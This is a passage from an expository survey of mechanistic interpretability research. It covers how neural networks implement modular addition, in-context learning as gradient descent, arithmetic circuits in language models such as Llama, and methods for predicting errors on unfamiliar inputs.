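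The pattern held across 703 trained models. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair of numbers that activated it most, then measured how far apart the distributions of these pairs were in different networks. The distance was 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and the side-by-side networks. A method that counts the holes in a cloud also classified most first-layer clouds in both kinds of transformer as discs. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

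Some of their other results suggest that the two kinds of transformer still differ. The two were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, which the researchers label a very strong difference, but only 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. In the networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also received a wave in *a* + *b*, which is what a clock would produce. The proof that excludes circles assumes that neurons receive no such wave, so it applies only approximately to these networks.

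These findings and those of Zhong and colleagues can both be right. Most of the variation in the activations comes from adding vectors, but a smaller part that comes from multiplication can still strongly affect how the outputs respond. The ordinary-attention networks are probably hybrids, which would also explain the gradient symmetricity of 33%. If so, the pure clock is an idealisation that these networks approach to different degrees.

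Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also place the torus in the same family as the disc, since adding its coordinates in pairs gives the disc. But this step loses information, because the disc puts 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 at the same point, while the torus keeps them apart.

### How finely to specify the procedure

Whether the pizza network and the clock network count as having the same mechanism depends on how much detail the designed procedure includes:

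| Procedure | Do both networks follow it? |
|---|---|
| Return the sum modulo *n* | Yes |
| Narrow down the answer on several circles and combine the results | Yes |
| On each circle, give the neurons the sum of the two vectors | Mostly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| On each circle, make the score depend on the difference between the numbers | Only the pizza network does so strongly |
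| Use particular frequencies and particular neurons | No, and two training runs of one design would usually differ too |

These answers are compatible except in the third row, because a network can implement both a detailed procedure and a coarser version of it. In the third row, Zhong and colleagues describe the clock network as adding angles at the point where Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a vector sum. More measurements can settle that disagreement, but not whether "the algorithm" of a network is the one in the second row or the one in the fourth.

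Researchers often settle by definition whether networks share an algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) say that networks share an algorithm if they perform the same computation with angles on circles, even when the effective number of neurons carrying it out ranges from about 154 to 254 out of 256. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, and point out that earlier work had used it for what happens on a single circle. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give different counts of the algorithms that networks learn.

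The choice is less arbitrary once we know what the explanation is for. To predict whether an intact network will add unfamiliar pairs correctly, the second row is enough, because clocks and pizzas both add them correctly. An engineer who plans to shrink the network to a single circle needs the fourth row, from which she can predict that a pizza will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other. The finer description also suggests which sums noise will disrupt first. A sensible rule is to use the coarsest description that still supports the required predictions.

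The developers' specification determines the level at which a mechanism counts as intended. The pizza network has an intended mechanism if they wanted any method that works for all pairs, but not if they specifically wanted it to add angles, even though it makes no mistakes.

A coarse description must also exclude the alternatives that matter. Llama, the language model mentioned earlier, also adds numbers on circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, and groups of neurons that each compute the sum modulo their own period. One neuron shows the same activation pattern for seven hours after 06:00 and for seven months after June, although the answers are 13:00 and January. The model apparently calculates 6 + 7 = 13 in both cases and converts 13 to January later. The small networks' circles close after *n* steps, so these networks get the answer modulo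 *n* directly. The description "adds numbers on circles" fits both, but it could lead a researcher to look for a 1 (for January) in Llama where the model represents 13.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a singular label such as "the addition circuit" suggests one self-contained mechanism, although researchers have often found several that interact.

### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

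A researcher might avoid the choice by comparing the networks directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks share a procedure without first stating what the procedure is. The method starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so the method samples them. It makes variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear map can convert each network's activations into the other's. Each original network should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other original if the two use different procedures, but not if they share one. The score, called congruity, is 0 if a network's own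 variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

The researchers tested congruity on transformers whose procedures they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates without sorting. Each procedure had 100 variants of different sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between the sorting procedures and the other two. A graded result like this suits cases such as the clock and the pizza better than a yes or no.

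They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with particular GPT-2 models, and the researchers could only guess why.

The comparison still depends on the chosen level of detail, which is why the researchers speak of interpretations instead of algorithms. At the most detailed level, each network is the only implementation of its procedure, so no two networks share one. If the level is so coarse that any network with the right outputs counts, all correct networks share the same procedure.

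In practice, the level depends on which changes the researcher makes to produce the variants. If she changes only components that a clock network does not use, its variants will still be clocks, and a pizza network may look different from them. If she also replaces multiplication with vector addition in some variants, the variants will include pizzas, and the difference should shrink or disappear. A congruity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which changes she allowed.

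## Is learning from examples in the prompt a form of gradient descent?

The clock and the pizza are candidate procedures for one kind of sum, but researchers have also used a functional analogy to explain a much more general ability, called in-context learning. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will often give the French translation. The model does better with more examples, although its weights stay fixed. One well-known explanation is that the model runs an optimiser internally, fitting a small model to the examples by gradient descent as it processes the prompt. Developers use the same procedure to train networks.

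The claim that a transformer "implements" gradient descent can mean three different things:

- **Expressible:** some setting of the weights would make the architecture carry out gradient descent.
- **Learned:** training on a particular task produces such weights.
- **Used:** a language model trained on ordinary text learns from its prompts in this way.

A proof that a network can implement gradient descent does not show that training leads it to do so. Even if training on regression problems does, a network trained on ordinary text may learn from examples in the prompt in some other way.

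### A gradient step done by attention

Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and targets that follow a hidden rule, such as *y* = 2*x*, and the network has to predict the target for a new input. The rule changes from prompt to prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers on such prompts, with 20 numbers in each input. Their normalised squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the fewest that determine the rule, and 0.0006 after 40. These errors are close to those of least squares, the standard method of choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error. But gradient descent is only one of several ways to compute a least-squares answer.

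In the same year, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer could take one gradient step. With one number per input, a weight *w* and *N* examples, the loss is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

and a step of size *η* changes the weight by

Δ*w* = −(*η*/*N*) Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

If the weight starts at zero, it becomes (*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is

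(*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*)

This is a sum over the examples, which is what attention computes. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns the scores into positive weights adding up to one. Each example's token holds an input and its target, and the last token holds the new input and a zero. The layer scores each example by multiplying its input by the new input, then multiplies the score by the negative of the example's target. It adds up the results, scales the sum by *η*/*N*, and adds it to the zero. A final step reverses the sign.

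With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so it predicts 3 for the input 3. The attention layer gives the two examples scores of 3 and 6, and the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. Both predictions fall short of the correct answer, 6, because one step covers only half the distance to the correct weight.

The layer also subtracts the current prediction from each example's target, which leaves the examples as (1, 1) and (2, 2). The targets are now the remaining errors, so a second identical layer raises the prediction by 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, to 4.5. A second gradient step raises the weight to 1.5, which gives the same prediction.

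No activation in this network holds the weight. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) consider this a limit of the analogy, because gradient descent updates parameters and a transformer only transforms data. The objection is not decisive, because an alignment map can recover the weight from the changed targets. For example, if the target for the input 1 has fallen from 2 to 1, the weight must be 1.

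However, a single layer can be described equally well as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that doesn't involve fitting a model. The layer predicts by adding up the known targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but argue that it applies only to a single layer, since deeper networks correct the targets repeatedly.

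### What training finds in one layer

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces this construction by training one linear attention layer on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. They tuned the step size of a hand-set layer on 10,000 problems, then compared the two layers on another 10,000.

The two layers made almost identical predictions, so their input-output mappings are nearly the same. The researchers also measured how sensitive each prediction was to each number in the new input. Because the prediction is linear in that input, these sensitivities are the weights of the model that the layer has in effect fitted to the examples. The sensitivities also agreed almost perfectly between the two layers. Both results would be the same if the trained layer reached the same fitted model by a method other than gradient descent.

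Comparing the layers' weights is more direct. After correcting for a difference in scale, the researchers averaged the trained weights with the hand-set ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as either original. Averaging two layers that worked differently would often produce a layer that performed poorly. The trained matrices also visibly matched the hand-set ones, and in a layer this simple, the matrices show the whole mechanism.

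Both layers also failed in the same way, doing much worse when the inputs were larger than in training, because a step size that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. An exact least-squares solver would not have this problem. When the researchers reduced each layer's updates to 75% of their size and applied the layer 50 times in a row, the loss fell equally for both.

Later proofs explain the agreement. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that one gradient step gives the lowest possible loss for a single linear attention layer on this kind of task. According to *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024), other researchers proved that training converges to this solution. The layer therefore learns gradient descent because it can't implement anything better, but a larger network may be able to.

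### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, so von Oswald and colleagues revised the procedure into GD++, which also reshapes the inputs at every layer. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in one direction than in another, because a step small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the shallow one. GD++ multiplies each curvature *λ* by (1 − *γλ*)². With *γ* = 0.1, curvatures of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8.

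GD++ matched a trained five-layer network almost perfectly, but the researchers had chosen it after plain gradient descent fell short, and had tuned two numbers per layer to get the match. Simply averaging the weights also raised the loss, although it had not done so for a two-layer network that used the same weights twice.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a different procedure. Iterative Newton's method is a second-order method, meaning that it takes account of how the loss curves as well as its slope. It improves an estimate of the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the correct weight is Σ*xy*/Σ*x*² = 10/5, so the procedure has to find 1/5 without dividing. It replaces a guess *m* with 2*m* − 5*m*², and its estimate of the weight is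 10*m*. If *m* starts at 0.1, the estimates compare with those of gradient descent as follows:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at every step, whereas Newton's method squares the relative error (the error as a fraction of the answer). Gradient descent therefore needs four, eight and sixteen steps to reach Newton's third, fourth and fifth estimates.

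Fu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design and ordinary softmax attention. They trained a separate readout for each layer to make predictions from its activations, then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent produced errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of those steps. In another test, the inputs had 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the rest. The transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

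These results are strong evidence that the layers don't each take one plain gradient step, but much weaker evidence that they use Newton's method. BFGS, another fast method, matched the layers similarly, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can carry out Newton's method at one iteration per layer, but the trained network progressed about three times as fast, so it does not use that construction.

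An intervention could distinguish the procedures better than matching predictions can. Gradient descent computes each estimate from the previous one, so resetting the third estimate from 1.75 to 0 should make the fourth 1. Newton's method computes the next estimate from *m*, so resetting the third estimate without changing *m* should not affect the fourth.

However, the dispute is narrower than the names suggest. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++ can converge at a second-order rate. Lutz and colleagues found the same rule by working from the weights. They trained linear attention networks to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They then rounded the weights and removed small ones, checking that performance did not suffer, until the pattern in each layer depended on only three numbers. This rule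 reproduced the activations of every layer with a relative squared error below 0.0006. Matching the network's intermediate states is better evidence than matching only its predictions.

Lutz and colleagues note that, for regression, their rule is GD++. It reshapes the inputs much as Newton's method does when inverting a matrix, and corrects the targets much as gradient descent does. So researchers can agree on the calculation and still disagree about what to call it, as they could with the clock and pizza algorithms.

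### What other networks learn

Linear attention can easily express these procedures because it multiplies activations together directly. Ordinary softmax attention is less suitable. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two heads came closer, apparently because one cancelled unwanted terms from the other. Gradient descent depends on accurate multiplication, and *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single softmax head cannot square its inputs exactly.

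Liu and colleagues then tested how precisely standard transformers solve regression problems that have an exact answer. The transformers' squared error stopped improving at about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. Increasing the scale of the problems tenfold made the transformer's error 10⁸ times larger, but gradient descent remained precise. These transformers did not learn gradient descent in the sense a numerical analyst would accept, though they may still approximate it on problems like those in training.

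The same experiments show a gap between what a network can express and what it learns. Liu and colleagues used architectures that can represent precise gradient steps, including linear attention, but standard training only reduced the error to about 10⁻⁵. A special training method reduced the error for a single step nearly to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. But they trained that network to reproduce gradient steps, so its success does not show that a network trained only on the final answers would learn them.

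Some networks apparently use neither gradient descent nor Newton's method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a transformer that computes the least-squares answer directly, using the step that normalises a layer's activations to do the division. Transformers trained with a penalty that favours weights near zero mainly used this method, but one training run may have found another way to divide. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports a related direct solution in a trained transformer with masked attention, which lets tokens receive information only from certain positions. Both studies used the least-squares estimate itself as the training target, which may have encouraged the networks to compute it directly.

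What a network learns also depends on its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if most training problems have inputs with a similar spread, a network can do better than plain gradient descent by building in a correction for that spread, but the correction will be wrong for inputs with a different spread. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites evidence that transformers trained on least-squares problems fail when the prompts come from a different distribution, and that their behaviour reflects the training distribution, which true least squares would not depend on.

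Longer training can also change the procedure. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, for a given variety of training tasks, models first behaved more like a predictor that generalises to new tasks and later more like one that had memorised the training set of tasks. A claim that training produces a particular procedure therefore has to specify the architecture, the data and the stage of training.

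### Pretrained language models

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) made the boldest version of the claim, that language models implicitly perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the supporting experiments did not resemble the training of real language models. Researchers had trained transformers on long series of regression prompts, all in the same format, whereas real language models acquire in-context learning while being trained to predict ordinary text.

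Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-set weights with real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This rules out a literal copy of the construction, but the model could still do the same calculation using matrices with hardly any zeros if it stored inputs and targets along rotated directions.

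Their argument about the order of the examples is harder to answer. A gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning were equivalent to gradient descent, reordering the examples in the prompt would not matter either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than when the researchers trained the model on the same examples with optimisers that can be sensitive to order. This is good evidence against exact equivalence. A model could still contain a gradient-like component alongside others that respond to order, but gradient descent would then explain only part of its in-context learning.

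The researchers also compared the model's answers after it read up to eight examples in the prompt with its answers after gradient training on the same examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate. With gradient training, accuracy on the news task was 42% after eight examples and 69% after 512. The lists of likely words also differed more between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

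A low overlap between word lists can mean different settings of the same algorithm, because gradient training with different step sizes and durations also produced lists that had little in common. Most of the theory also concerns a small model inside the transformer, not the transformer's own weights. Shen and colleagues updated only parts of the network where such a model might be, and the gap remained, but they could not search every possible part. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

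*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) shows that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change to the block's weights. For example, suppose that a weight is 2 and that earlier text raises the incoming activation from 3 to 4.5. The product is then 9, which a weight of 3 would have produced without the earlier text. One can rewrite any change of input as a change of weight in this way if the original activation is not zero, even in a network with random weights that learns nothing from its prompt. The equivalence therefore does not settle whether learning from examples in the prompt is a form of gradient descent.

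The paper also shows that these changes take the form of gradient steps on a suitably constructed loss. But the changes differ from token to token, and they do not directly give a single set of updated weights that works for every question. The paper therefore offers the equivalence as a way to describe the effect of context, and it is not evidence that the model computes a gradient.

Work on the components of pretrained models has identified other candidate mechanisms for in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studied models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and distinguished induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, from related function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples illustrate. Neither description includes a loss or a step size. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction could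 be a special case of learning by gradient descent. If the analogy with gradient descent is loose enough to include copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, finding an induction head will confirm it, but the analogy will no longer predict how the model's errors shrink from layer to layer.

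## When a network follows the designed procedure only in part

Gradient descent describes only part of what language models do with the examples in a prompt. Networks also follow the designed procedure for arithmetic only in part. That procedure is much simpler than gradient descent, and researchers can say more exactly which parts of it are missing.

The obvious designed procedure to compare with a network's addition is column addition with carrying. A network trained only on addition can contain a separable adder. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer on six-digit addition, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger network. They then trained the larger network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and it used the copied adder for both. General language models, however,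 learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and many never receive the digits separately. Llama 3 reads every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so its input for 27 + 35 doesn't separate the units from the tens.

### Rules, helices and two paths

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the designed procedure in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J models, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position of the prompt. The MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer there, and need only about 200 neurons per layer.

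Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a property of one number, such as being even. The researchers listed rules of this kind and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one of them. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly raises the scores of some answers and the right answer ends up with the highest total.

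To test this, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

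Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three use the clock procedure. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which is like a spiral staircase. If each turn takes ten steps, the position around the staircase gives the last digit and the height gives the size, so 36 is directly below 46. The full representation has one height and four circles. For a number *a*, it consists of *a* itself and the pairs

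(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on one sum and replaced its state for the first number with the state that the helix formula gives for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used GPT-J's actual state for that number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

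Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. Their evidence therefore covers the inputs and outputs of that calculation but doesn't show whether it adds angles, as the clock requires. They also say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use at once.

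The two accounts are more similar than you would expect from their titles. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 3 is described in one as following a rule and in the other as marking a place on the ten-step circle. Switching it off should reduce accuracy on the same sums under either description, so the experiments with single rules cannot decide between them. The accounts differ mainly on whether the neurons' contributions fit together under one formula for all sums or are a collection of separate regularities.

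Anthropic had considered whether Claude adds by looking up memorised sums or by the longhand method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found a mixture of estimation and lookup. One path estimates the sum, and another determines the last digit, using a feature that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. An estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out 95 from the numbers ending in 5. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It could have learned that description from human-written text, so the description is poor evidence of how it calculates.

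This procedure shares a units step with column addition but replaces the carry with an estimate. An intervention could distinguish the two procedures. Suppose a researcher copies everything the network computes from the units digits of 36 + 51 into its run on 36 + 59. Column addition would then have a units digit of 7 and no carry, so it would give 87. A network with the two paths should give 97, the number ending in 7 closest to its estimate, provided the estimate stays near 95.

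### Counting months in base 10

The most thorough study of this kind, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The offsets ran up to two full cycles, giving 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays and 1,152 about hours. It also used 10,000 ordinary sums for comparison.

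The natural template was a modular clock. Earlier work had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles, and that small transformers use circles for modular addition. Llama might therefore add six months to August by rotating around the circle to February, without representing the number 14.

Llama's mistakes are evidence against the idea that it adds months by moving around a circle. On a circle, "four months after November" is no harder than "four months after January". But Llama answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, and only 55% when it fell in a later one. The gap was similar for hours and slightly smaller for weekdays. Large offsets explain some of the gap, but even when the starting month's number plus the offset was no more than 24, Llama answered only 68% of the later-year questions correctly.

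The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the starting point with the offset. Just before the position-by-position block in layer 18, swapping either variable gave the predicted answer 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. Just after the block, the accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points and a variable for the answer appeared, so the block seems to combine the two inputs. Ordinary addition followed the same pattern in the same layer, although its two inputs were harder to separate, with accuracies of only 62% and 64%.

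A modular clock could also operate in layer 18, so these results don't show which procedure the model uses. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so a modular clock would represent them identically, while ordinary addition would keep them distinct. To test which the model does, the researchers copied its state after layer 18 from month questions into ordinary sums, using only the directions that held the answers.

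Copying the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made Llama answer 14. Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted total more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. It never gave a month. Totals of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, as ordinary addition predicts. In the other direction, copying the state from 6 + 8 into a month question changed the answer to February. These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

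The same experiment helps explain the mistakes. When Llama answered a month question wrongly, the copied state still produced the right total in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, it produced 30. So when the model gets a question wrong, it has often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. The researchers did not work out how it does the conversion.

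They did identify 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block, that do much of the adding. They chose neurons whose outputs lie largely along the directions for the answer to ordinary sums, then switched off either these neurons or all the others in the block. The figures for the cyclic tasks cover offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Accuracy of the intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in the block |
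|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The same 28 neurons matter when the questions are worded differently. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy on all six other wordings the researchers tried. When the researchers kept only these neurons in the block, accuracy stayed level or rose for weekdays and months. It fell from 86% to 79% on one question about hours and from 39% to 20% on another, about the time of a flight.

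The neurons form groups that each compute the sum for one period, from 2 to 100. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's place on the group's circle. This is evidence that the neurons work together under one formula, which a loose collection of rules would not require. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers, such as an odd number in place of an even one.

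Some of the evidence is weaker. For weekdays, the copied states produced totals that were four too high, so the researchers decided afterwards that Monday must count as 5. In another experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. The two choices are compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 fall at the same point on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Still, choosing a numbering to fit the results makes a match easier to get. The researchers also tried to change the totals directly by moving the state along the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method still largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January".

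"Base-10 addition" here refers to the periods of the circles. It does not mean that Llama adds in columns, since nothing in the account acts as a carry, and the search for one in the same model, described earlier, found only a spurious feature. The study therefore replaced one template with another that fits better, but only for the adding step.

### Three kinds of partial match

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, expect the relationship between networks and symbolic procedures to fall somewhere between straightforward implementation and complete difference. They suggest that symbolic systems often describe the problem a network has to solve, while the network's own processes only approximate that description. If so, column addition may be useful for checking a model's answers but a poor description of how the model reaches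 them.

"Somewhere between" covers several situations with different consequences. Suppose that interventions on a proposed carry have the predicted result 90% of the time. The network might be doing any of these:

- **Following the procedure noisily.** It computes a carry for every sum, but the signal is sometimes too weak to change the tens digit.
- **Mixing procedures.** It carries for most sums but looks up a few familiar ones, such as 25 + 25, in a memorised table. It could also run both methods on every sum and combine their answers.
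- **Using heuristics that agree with the procedure on common inputs.** It has many narrow rules about ranges, last digits and even numbers, which together usually give the right sum. The supposed carry is a pattern that these rules happen to produce on the tested sums.

A researcher cannot distinguish these cases by average accuracy, so she has to look at the 10% of interventions that fail. She can start by inserting a clearer carry signal, such as the average state over many sums that need a carry. If the network follows the procedure noisily, this should fix most of the failures.

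If the network mixes procedures, repairing the carry will fail for sums like 25 + 25, because the answer comes from the table whatever the carry is. Disabling the components that hold the table should then let the carry affect the answer again. If the network uses a set of heuristics, neither step should help much. A carry signal found on one group of sums should stop working on sums that need different rules, and disabling a rule should cause errors only on the sums it covers.

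These predictions are harder to test in practice, because other components may compensate for the ones she disables, and an unusually strong signal may activate a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. She therefore needs to try several kinds of intervention and test them on sums that she did not use to find the signal.

In the arithmetic studies, Llama's mistakes with months look like the output of a faulty two-step procedure, since the total is often right when the month is wrong. But the errors in the second step, which converts the total to a month, follow regular patterns instead of scattering at random. The conversion could therefore be a set of heuristics that works best for small totals, rather than a noisy version of the designed step.

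Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 are better described as a single procedure that differs from the schoolbook one. They are not a mixture in this sense, because neither path can produce the sum alone. A network that only partly matches one template may fully match another, so researchers should try other templates before they attribute the mismatch to noise.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. If the model failed because it had too few rules for some inputs, the wrong answers should have involved fewer of the neurons that implement rules. The wrong answers involved more of these neurons on average, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The sample was small, but this result fits a noisy procedure at least as well as gaps in a set of rules.

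What a researcher can infer depends on which of these cases applies. If the network follows the procedure noisily, she can expect it to handle new sums the same way, with some errors. If it mixes procedures, she can expect this only for inputs that the matched parts process. If it uses heuristics, the match gives her little reason to trust the network on unusual inputs, even if accuracy was high on common ones.

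### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually want to know whether a particular answer is right, especially when the input differs from those they have tested. Geiger and colleagues argued that a good match should help with this, and cited work on prices in different currencies. That work is Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, which used five tasks and mainly tested Llama 3 8B Instruct:

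- **Names:** give the name that appears only once in a sentence, a version of the indirect-object task.
- **Prices:** say whether a price lies between two others.
- **Cities:** give the country that a city is in.
- **Exam questions:** choose the right option in a multiple-choice test on many subjects.
- **Harry Potter:** obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the books when asked where a passage comes from.

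For each task, the researchers took a procedure from earlier work and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the model. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the procedure, such as using Chinese names or another currency. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. With Chinese names, for example, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83%.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the located variable still plays the same role on a new input. In the names task, the variable records whether to give the first or second name. The researchers copy its state from a sentence with Chinese names into several familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If the copied state is "second", the model should give the second name in each familiar sentence. The more often this works, the higher the estimated probability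 that the model's answer to the sentence with Chinese names is right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but each prediction takes several extra runs of the model.

They compared this with two standard approaches. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own output. The other trains a probe on examples of right and wrong answers, using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

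The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On familiar inputs, no method was consistently best. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on names, compared with 0.935 for confidence, but the probe did better on prices and confidence did better on exam questions. The differences were larger on unfamiliar inputs. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, which have several versions, the table gives the best result:

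| Change to the input | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: all examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
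| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes the researchers tried. Its advantage was largest on names and prices, where they knew the procedure well. For the exam questions, they knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer to a question about law or algebra. Even this partial knowledge helped a little when they added a misleading option.

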